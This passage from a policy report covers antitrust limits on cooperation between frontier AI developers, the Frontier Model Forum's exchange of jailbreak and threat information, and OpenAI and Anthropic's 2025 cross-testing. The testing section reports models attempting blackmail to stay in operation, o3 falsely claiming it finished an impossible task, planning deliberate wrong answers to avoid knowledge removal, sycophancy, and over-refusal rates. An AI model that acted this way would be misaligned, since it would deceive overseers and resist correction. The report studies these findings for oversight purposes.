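Standards are riskier still, because buyers and governments may treat a product that fails one as unsafe. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company, Hydrolevel, had developed a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at the market leader was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the Society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and its chairman wrote a reply that made them sound dangerous. The market leader's salespeople then showed the reply to customers. The Supreme Court held the Society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though it had not approved their scheme.

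In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used electrical code. They recruited about 230 people to join the body that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The recruits followed the body's voting rules, and the proposal to allow plastic tubing lost by four votes. The steel companies argued that this was only lobbying, which antitrust law generally permits, because many governments copied the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because the body was private and included companies with a financial interest in the result.

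Both cases matter for any AI standards body that developers control, including the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. For instance, a rule that every model must pass a $50 million test programme might reduce risk but would also keep out small companies. An unnamed expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. A body can reduce this danger by giving customers and small developers real votes, publishing the reasons for its decisions and hearing appeals. In 2004, Congress extended the 1984 Act's limit on damages to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them.

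### Agreements to delay or limit products

Agreements to hold back products carry the most risk, because they resemble the output limits that courts treat as illegal per se. A safety motive gives little protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a private group could not overrule it.

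In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to coordinate a slowdown in work on the most advanced AI systems so that researchers could understand the threats better. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly embraced the essay. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked for an exemption from the usual ban on such cooperation. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months.

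The case for acting together is that a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. Just Security gives two examples. Several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but none may want to wait longer than the others. They might also limit early access to trusted partners, to stop Chinese developers from distilling the model. That would achieve little if a competitor released a comparable model to everyone, because the Chinese developers could distill that one instead.

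Members of a price cartel also need one another's cooperation, because each would lose sales by raising its price alone. A safety pause can therefore look like a cartel to a court, and it may both serve safety and limit competition. A developer whose next model is late would gain from persuading its rivals to wait, even if its safety concerns were sincere.

A developer can lawfully delay its own model, and several developers can jointly ask Congress to require a delay. The antitrust problem arises when they promise one another to wait. Congress could solve it by requiring the delay itself, since companies that obey a law need no private agreement. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. But President Trump had dismissed existential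 fears about AI as "a hoax", so neither looked likely in the autumn of 2026, which left a new antitrust exemption as the remaining option.

An agreement exempted under American law could still break European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly forbids agreements that "limit or control" technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines apply these conditions to information exchange, joint research and standards.

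Technical cooperation can break competition law. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen met to discuss systems for cleaning diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete on cleaning it better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. The lesson for AI developers is that a joint safety standard should set a minimum that members are free to exceed.

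### The exemption bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) contains the exemption that AI companies could use. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and House members introduced a companion the same day. The Senate bill would protect exchanges of information and assistance about listed AI security risks. These include theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.

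The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI. This protection could cover a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed, although Claims Journal describes the bill as a narrow carve-out for sharing information. The companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction before they began. They would not have to wait for approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

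A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk. Other purposes could make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action. A company that also gained time to catch up with a rival would find this test hard to meet. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, even if the companies had met the test.

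The bill has some notable gaps:

- **Secrecy.** The government would have to withhold the notices from the public. Outsiders might not learn that a slowdown agreement existed, let alone whether its members had kept to it.
- **Price-fixing and market-sharing.** The clause that rules these out refers only to exchanges of information, not to agreements on delay. The exclusive-purpose test should catch most abuses, but an explicit ban would be clearer.
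- **Customer lists and future plans.** CISA 2015 denies protection to exchanges of both, whereas the bill's list of forbidden exchanges mentions only prices and costs. Companies may need to share details of suspicious accounts to fight distillation, and release plans to coordinate a delay, but these are also the details that a cartel would want.

The Senate referred the bill, S. 5105, to its Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*). Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also secured a narrow version of the exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In mid-September, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks and Schiff proposal was part of that bill. The Bloomberg story, carried by Claims Journal, described the chances of any AI proposal passing before the end of the year as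 slim. Congress could still pass the exemption in the defence act while S. 5105 stays in committee, so anyone who wants to rely on it would need to check the final act.

### Who says the law is in the way

The companies and their representatives disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. But Google endorsed the exemption bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). In his June testimony to Congress, Meserole, the FMF's director, asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under existing law, especially about distillation, but not for an exemption.

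Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different kinds of cooperation. Lehane is probably right about technical safety talks, but wrong if the talks include a promise to slow down. Meserole's request is about sharing information, and guidance may be enough for that.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty about antitrust law has held companies back from cooperating. Just Security quotes Meserole saying that FMF members were cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had not talked about countering it at all. This is consistent with Bloomberg's report in April that three members were using the Forum to detect distillation, because detecting it is only the first step. But the evidence comes mostly from the companies, their lawyers and people who want an exemption. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and blaming antitrust law looks better than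 admitting to them.

The government has been hostile to an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption. He feared that the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. This was his personal opinion, but the administration later took a similar view (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

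Ferguson's objection is strong against agreements to delay products, which could protect the leading companies from competition, but weak against sharing attack data, especially if small developers can join. Congress could therefore pass the bill's first part without its second.

Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One argued that officials can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair an outdated law. But in late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They have since asked for comments on a replacement.

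A serious weakness of agency guidance is that it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. On 21 September, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit that accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, and public praise for the same essay is not an agreement. But the companies must pay to defend themselves, whatever the agencies think of the case.

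### Safeguards, and which of them outsiders can use

A joint initiative can lower its legal risk without waiting for Congress. Some of the usual safeguards also make the initiative easier for outsiders to check.

| Safeguard | How it lowers legal risk | What it lets outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Members know which subjects they must not discuss. | Whether the group has strayed from its purpose, if it publishes the scope |
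| Lawyer at meetings | The lawyer can stop a conversation that turns to prices or release plans. | Almost nothing, because legal advice is confidential |
| Neutral intermediary | Someone who doesn't compete with the members removes commercial details before passing data on. | How much members share and what comes of it, if the intermediary may publish totals |
| Limits on use | Members keep shared warnings away from their sales and product teams. | Whether members comply, if an outside assessor can inspect their controls |
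| Public minutes | Members have a record that they discussed security. | Who attended, what they discussed and what they decided |

A neutral intermediary is especially useful against distillation. Each developer could send it a list of suspicious accounts with the details scrambled, and the intermediary could alert two developers when the same account appeared on both lists, without showing either developer the rest of the other's list. Limits on how shared information is used, such as those the FMF sets for its members, are harder to enforce. An engineer can't forget a rival's plans after hearing them, so it is safer not to share the plans at all.

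Public minutes help outsiders most, but a group should hold back technical details of a weakness until members have fixed it. It should also leave out each company's future release dates, because publishing them could help rivals coordinate.

Members that remain unsure can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it currently expects to challenge a plan. The Department publishes the request and its answer, so outsiders can read what the companies propose. Just Security objects that the process often takes months, which makes it useless in an emergency, but a standing exchange like the one in the information-sharing agreement the FMF's members signed in March 2025 can wait a few months for an answer. If a company says for years that antitrust law prevents it from cooperating, outsiders should ask whether it has ever requested a letter.

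## Exchanging threat information between rivals

The main exchange of threat information between frontier AI developers operates under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed in March 2025. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that finds a serious weakness in its model can apparently keep quiet about it without breaking the agreement.

### How the exchange works

The Frontier Model Forum began by helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on the misuse of its models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members' lawyers and technical experts then worked with the Forum for about a year to decide what a fuller exchange should cover.

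The companies settled on three categories of information to share. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in the models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to get into a model or tamper with it, and a report may describe a suspected attacker or the signs left by an attack. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or acting without human control. Companies are probably most reluctant to share information about these capabilities, because it can reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do.

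In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum said it kept the scope narrow so that the exchange would connect the teams working on these particular risks. It warned that a vague mandate can send people too many reports they can't use, while the person who needs a warning never gets it. The brief also lists the nine ways a company may use what it receives.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
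|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Get better at spotting attackers and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Train a model to close a known safety gap, for instance with synthetic examples |
| Incident response | Prepare plans for a similar attack |
| Model evaluations | Write tests that look for the same weakness |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against a known method of attack |
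| Safety research | Study AI safety and help others to test models independently |
| Safety guidance | Write internal safety policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for odd behaviour, unauthorised access and misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair gaps in its own systems |

The permitted uses overlap a good deal, and none of them covers sales, pricing or product planning. The line between permitted and commercial use is least clear for model development, because training that closes a safety gap can also make a model more useful to customers. The Forum hasn't said whether anyone checks that members keep to the list, or what happens to members that don't.

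The Frontier Model Forum describes its legal and technical arrangements only in general terms. These arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect members' intellectual property and are meant to satisfy antitrust law. Its *Publications* page lists several descriptions of the agreement but not the agreement itself, so outsiders can't tell who inside a company may read a rival's report or how long it must stay secret.

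In February 2026, the Forum planned to test sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could share with governments. Full members must show, among other things, that they have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). Including more companies would warn more potential targets, but a report could also leak from more places.

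### A jailbreak report from discovery to fix

The Forum hasn't published its procedure step by step. The following invented case combines what it has described with ordinary practice in software security.

A tester at Company A finds a way of wording requests that gets the company's model to help with a dangerous biology experiment. Colleagues try it twenty times, and it works twelve times. By day 4, the company has added a filter that blocks the known wordings. It could have warned its rivals on day 1, but a leak would have left its own model exposed.

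On day 5, A's security team confirms that the jailbreak fits the vulnerabilities category and removes customer details and anything about unreleased products. It then sends the jailbreak's wording and the test results through the Forum's secure channel to named staff at the other companies.

Company B's safety team tries the jailbreak on its own model the next day. The original wording fails, but a slightly altered version works. The team writes several hundred more variations, trains a safeguard to recognise them and checks that the model still answers ordinary questions from biology students. The fix goes live on day 14. B also sends its altered version to A. It gets past A's filter, so A has to repair its model again.

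Both companies gain here. But if B had left the report unread, the Forum could still have truthfully said that its members had shared information. Outsiders should therefore care more about the fix on day 14 than the report on day 5.

B's team also has to decide how urgent the warning is. The Forum proposed a common scale for this in November 2026. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the scale would grade a jailbreak by the capabilities it unlocks, its scope and how easy it is to use. Security teams already rank ordinary software flaws in a similar way.

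A dispute in June 2026 shows why a common scale could help. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, for more than two weeks over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the two sides had no shared factual basis and improvised the rules. A scale would have given both sides the same questions to answer, though it wouldn't have settled whether to withdraw the models.

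### Sharing, reporting and responding

When one company warns another about a threat, it is sharing information. People often confuse this with incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority, and incident response, which means dealing with the damage. The Forum's May brief makes roughly the same distinctions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
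| When it happens | Continuously, often before any harm | After an event that meets a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments | The developer and an authority | The developer's own teams, with outside help if needed |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Public oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |
| Why companies do it | They choose to | The law usually requires it | They need to stop the harm |

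In the invented case, nobody had misused the jailbreak, so A only needed to share information. If a customer had used it to cause serious harm, A would also have had to close the account and find out what the customer had obtained. It might have had to report the incident to the authorities too. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, generally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

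The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it is not involved in mandatory reporting. It argues for keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting, because companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. This is a good argument in the case of near misses, which members might otherwise never mention. But the separation means five rivals could learn of a serious incident before the regulator or the victims do.

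Telling rivals about an incident should neither create nor satisfy a legal duty to report it. This rule would deal with most of the problem, because the duty would then depend only on what happened. Confidential sharing can also leave a public record, as it does in American aviation. NASA collects safety reports from pilots and others for the aviation regulator, removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

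### Why a member might hold back

Each member gains from the others' reports but loses something by sending its own. Suppose a report is worth 5 to the company that receives it, and the sender loses 2, in staff time and in what the report reveals about its weaknesses. The table shows what two companies gain from each combination of choices.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 2, B gains 5 |
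| **A withholds** | A gains 5, B loses 2 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it withholds. The same is true for B, so two companies that each follow their own interest will share nothing, although each would gain 3 if both shared.

This can change if the companies choose again every month and B stops sharing for good once A withholds. By withholding, A then gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, instead of 3 every month. If *p* is the chance that the exchange survives from one month to the next, A can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) from sharing. That is at least 5 whenever *p* is 40% or more, so even a fairly unstable exchange could keep both companies sharing.

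The threat of retaliation works only if B notices that A is withholding, which is hard because a company that hides its findings looks just like one that has found nothing. And in a group of six, a member that stops sharing to punish one free rider also hurts the other four.

Economists studied this problem long before frontier AI. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Sharing information lets a firm reach the same level of security for less money, so each firm spends less, although security may still improve overall. Without a further incentive, however, firms break their agreement to share and try to free-ride on one another's spending, and the industry invests too little in security.

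*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers to the analysis. In its model, sharing is more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and larger firms benefit more from it. Frontier developers are large and sell fairly similar products, so if the model is right, they should have a lot to gain from sharing.

In the 2003 model, companies that share information spend less on their own security, whereas in the 2005 model sharing and investment reinforce each other. Both models are theoretical, and neither is about AI. Still, a developer that cuts its security budget after joining an exchange isn't necessarily free riding, since an honest member might do the same. It would be more worrying if the developer also stopped sharing information.

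### How other industries deal with free riders

Many American industries have an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, through which companies warn one another about attacks. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged industries to set them up, and the financial industry launched its centre, FS-ISAC, the next year. Its members pay dues that rise with their size. They can submit reports anonymously, and they mark each report to show how widely recipients may share it.

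These rules mostly make sharing easier and do little to punish free riders. A bank that pays its dues but never reports an attack still receives the warnings. The dues pay for analysts, whose own work keeps the centre useful when few members contribute. Anonymity would probably help AI developers less than banks, because only six developers belong to the Forum's exchange and an engineer may recognise which company's model a jailbreak was written for.

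The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, requires every member to contribute threat information and scores the contributions against a minimum. This suits companies that see new malicious software every day. A quota for serious jailbreaks would work less well, since a careful AI developer might have few to report and could fill its quota with trivial ones.

AI developers could instead promise to test every warning they receive and to send back the result by a deadline. The Forum could easily see who missed the deadline. The promise wouldn't force anyone to reveal a weakness it found itself, but it would stop members from taking warnings and giving nothing back.

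### What became of the American AI-ISAC

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government planned an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI, which the Department of Homeland Security was to set up with two other federal bodies. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. The information technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, was less keen on a new body. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing ones.

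Progress on the centre was slow. On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency spoke of an "ongoing policy dialogue" about it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He told reporters that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies and that there was no timeline.

The government then turned to other arrangements. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* notes that the clearinghouse resembles the planned ISAC. The administration had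 set up the group by mid-July, but the White House cyber director did not say which developers had joined (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).

On 4 October, Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, Andersen's agency, which had been working on the ISAC, was absent from public discussion of the task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November, members discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, but they had adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

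The government does not appear to have launched the AI-ISAC by early December 2026, so legislators should confirm its status before counting on it to fill gaps in information sharing. The clearinghouse does part of the AI-ISAC's job, but the executive order assigns it software flaws, not jailbreaks, stolen models or dangerous capabilities. Hersman also points out that government and industry have no established channel for warnings about biological misuse.

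The name AI-ISAC can mislead because a private group in Florida also uses it. That group, which announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), is not the centre that the government planned.

### The distillation case

The best-known use of the Forum's exchange is the joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. Bloomberg reported the effort on 6 April 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Two days later, FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) said the companies had announced the plan and would report publicly on what they found. Bloomberg's account doesn't support this, so outsiders shouldn't assume the companies have promised to report publicly.

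Free riding is less of a problem when companies share information about distillation than about jailbreaks, because a company may have to supply its own data to benefit. Suppose an intermediary compares two companies' lists of suspicious accounts. If a match is worth 5 to each company and the work of preparing a list subtracts 2, each gains 3 when both contribute. A company that withholds its list gets no match and gains nothing.

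The companies justify this work on security grounds. The Frontier Model Forum's warning that copies of a model may lack its safeguards is plausible, since a copier can discard the original's refusals and train only on its helpful answers. Researchers could measure the danger by comparing how often a copy and its original refuse the same harmful requests.

But the companies would want to stop copying even if every copy were safe. FDD, a think tank that supports the effort, calls distillation a significant business risk because many leading Chinese models are cheaper than American ones or free to run. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's announcement about distillation also defended US export controls on AI chips. The definition of adversarial distillation also fits a commercial motive, because it depends on a company's terms of service rather than on how dangerous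 the copied abilities are.

Anthropic says the copying campaigns it uncovered targeted skills such as reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Customers pay for these skills, but coding also helps hackers, so the choice of skills doesn't settle the question.

The companies' choices would reveal more. If security is their main aim, they should give priority to accounts that try to extract dangerous abilities, warn developers outside the Forum, and treat anyone who copies their models the same way, whether American or Chinese. Another test is whether they keep to the nine permitted uses, which seem to cover blocking a fraudulent account but not using a rival's data to win a lawsuit or lobby for export controls.

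The security benefit is just as real when the motive is commercial, but outsiders should give the companies more credit for sharing information that brings them no commercial gain.

### Whether the exchange makes models safer

In its February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information in all three categories, and that this had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May, it said the information had led to improvements, which is a stronger claim because efforts can be supported and still fail. The Forum gave no counts, examples of fixes or outside verification for either claim.

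The claim is probably true in some form, since it would be surprising if six companies exchanged jailbreaks for a year and none of them repaired anything. But outsiders can't tell how many repairs the exchange led to, or whether the companies would soon have found the same weaknesses alone.

The Forum was most specific about dual-use prompts, which are questions that both a student and an attacker might ask. It used the exchange to develop guidance on how models should answer them and datasets for testing the answers. It said it aimed to share more about both later in 2026. In May it also promised further lessons from the exchange over the coming months. As of September, its list of publications showed no later update on information sharing.

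Some of the material shared through the Forum would help attackers, and members might stop sharing if they feared the consequences. These are good reasons to withhold the text of a jailbreak and the name of the company whose model it worked on, but much weaker reasons to withhold yearly totals. Lantern, an exchange through which technology companies fight child sexual abuse online, already publishes counts.

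| Figure the Forum could publish | What outsiders would learn | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per year, by category and severity | How much members share, and whether it is serious | Publish only after a delay |
| Number of members that sent at least one report | Whether some members only receive | Leave out the names |
| Share of jailbreaks that also worked on another member's model | Whether rivals really have weaknesses in common | Count only jailbreaks that members have fixed |
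| Share of warnings that the recipient already knew about | How much the exchange adds | Give one figure for the whole group |
| Typical time from warning to fix | Whether members act on what they receive | Leave out weaknesses that are still open |

None of these figures would reveal how to get past a safeguard. The number of contributing members is the most sensitive, because if five of the six had sent a report, people would try to guess which one hadn't. The Forum could give that figure to an outside assessor instead of publishing it.

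The number of reports is the easiest figure to publish, but it is easily misread. It might rise because members have become more open, because their models have become weaker, or because someone has started sending in trivial faults. It also measures activity rather than outcomes. The time from warning to fix comes closer to measuring an outcome, particularly if someone other than the recipient tests whether the fix works.

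## Testing one another's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on 27 August. This is still the fullest public example of AI rivals testing one another. The companies have since replaced all the models involved, so the scores don't apply to their current models, but the exercise shows what rivals can add as testers and where they fall short.

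### How the exercise worked

OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. All six models were already publicly available, and each company compared the other's models with its own.

The testers reached the models through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the models, because these would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore show how the models themselves behaved. A filter might have blocked the same requests from a member of the public.

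OpenAI tested whether a model obeys its developer's instructions when a user challenges them, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes, for example by breaking a promise and lying about it. Anthropic focused more on long conversations. According to an unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Anthropic also built fictional scenarios by hand and had an AI agent investigate each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time.

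Each company wrote the report on the tests it ran. Apollo Research, an outside assessor, helped OpenAI design the scheming tests, but OpenAI named no outside reviewer of its results.

### What the companies found

The most serious difference between the models concerned misuse. Simulated users asked for help making drugs, developing bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models, and often complied after little more than a direct request.

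| What the test measured | Tester | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with simulated misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini often gave detailed help. o3 was cautious. | Opus 4 resisted more, but not always. Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. |
| Refusing inappropriately in extreme cases | Anthropic | o3: about 4% | Sonnet 4: under 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | o3: 100% | Both models: 100% |
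| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini were strong. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. | Both models were strong, with some failures. |
| Declining factual questions without web access | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often in one test. | Up to 70% |

Anthropic also looked for sycophancy, meaning flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. In the worst cases, a model first questioned a simulated user's delusions and later endorsed them. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that o3 was the only model without a sycophancy problem, but the unofficial summary lists some sycophancy in every model.

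OpenAI's factual questions show how much a ranking can depend on the choice of score. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports that o3 gave 49% right answers and 51% wrong ones on SimpleQA, so it almost never declined to answer. In the joint exercise, OpenAI found that the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. A model that declines 70 questions out of 100 and gets half of the others right also has about that ratio, with 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones. It would rank far above o3 if scored on errors, but far below it if scored on correct answers. All the models did extremely well when they could search the web.

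Both companies published results that embarrassed them. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, and that every model, including its own, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. OpenAI reported that o3 claimed to have finished an impossible programming task. In another test, o3 planned to give wrong answers because it believed a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge.

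These admissions hurt OpenAI less than they might have, because it had launched GPT-5 about three weeks before the reports came out. It could respond to criticism of its older models by pointing to improvements in GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise.

### What a rival adds as a tester

A rival already employs people who know how such models fail, and it has tests that the model's developer has never used. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini did well on the company's main jailbreak test, which disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. But it often helped simulated criminals in Anthropic's tests. Both results can be true because Anthropic used longer conversations and sometimes gave the model permissive instructions beforehand. Someone who had read only OpenAI's jailbreak results would have thought o4-mini was safer than it was.

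Testing several companies' models together can also reveal weaknesses they share. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to tutor a student in maths without giving away the answer. OpenAI published a sample of prompts that each worked against at least five of the seven model versions tested, with the most effective working against six. This is better evidence that rivals' models share weaknesses than the Frontier Model Forum's report that its members exchange jailbreaks, although giving away a maths answer is harmless.

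It is less clear that the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI wrote that the faults Anthropic found in its models "generally align with our own active research priorities", and it listed no repairs made because of them. The findings may still have led OpenAI to prioritize some repairs.

A company has a commercial motive to look hard for faults in a rival's model, but the same motive can lead it to exaggerate them. When two companies test each other's models, each may also be tempted to be lenient, since it knows the other is writing a report on it. Readers of the 2025 reports can't rule out either bias, though the unflattering results make a deal to hide bad news less likely.

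The company under test also controls the tester's access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* notes that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. But a tester has some reason to soften its criticism if it may lose access to a product its own engineers use.

The exercise's most important gap was that it left out unreleased models. If a rival finds a fault before release, the developer can delay the launch before the fault hurts anyone. Companies can also test models already on sale without a joint initiative. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several later studies of other developers' models, including one from October 2025 that put more than 300,000 queries to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. A formal agreement is most useful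 when it gives testers access that ordinary customers can't get, such as to unreleased models or models with relaxed safeguards.

### How a test can favour one company

A test can be unfair without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers at Company A try 1,000 trick prompts on their own model and keep the 100 that work. They then try those 100 on Company B's model, and 40 work. B's model looks much safer, but only because A chose prompts that had worked on its own model. If B's engineers had instead chosen 100 prompts that worked on theirs, B's model would have failed all 100.

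OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions was biased against its own models. Its testers had found the prompts by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then reused them word for word on the other models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said it expected for this reason. OpenAI had also developed almost all of its scheming tests against its own smaller reasoning models. The two companies' models scored about the same on those tests, which may be slightly worse for Anthropic than it seems, because the tests targeted the weaknesses of OpenAI's models.

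Anthropic's methods were more likely to put its rival's models at a disadvantage. Most of its tests connected the models to simulated tools through plain text, which goes against OpenAI's advice to developers and may have handicapped the reasoning models. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, and a model may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own.

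Both companies disclosed these problems, and OpenAI also corrected for one. Its automatic grader had given the Claude models slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini in the main jailbreak test. Staff read many of the apparent failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. For example, when a prompt asked for help hiding a landlord's prejudice against certain tenants, the grader passed a blunt refusal but failed an answer that steered the landlord towards lawful criteria. By reporting this, OpenAI gave up an apparent win over a competitor, which is good evidence that it took the scoring seriously.

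Disclosure doesn't show how large the remaining biases were. VentureBeat reported that the companies hoped the exercise would help businesses choose the best models for their needs. It was poorly suited to this, since OpenAI itself warned that the tests did not allow exact comparisons.

Tests by someone who doesn't sell a frontier model avoid part of the problem. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 frontier models on the same 904 scenarios, checked the automatic judges against human ratings, and published the whole set. Anyone can now repeat the test, but developers can also train on it, so a better score next year might not mean better behaviour.

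### Why there was no second round

OpenAI and Anthropic had not published a second round of joint testing by early December 2026, although they came close to agreeing on one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company promised not to keep the other's data.

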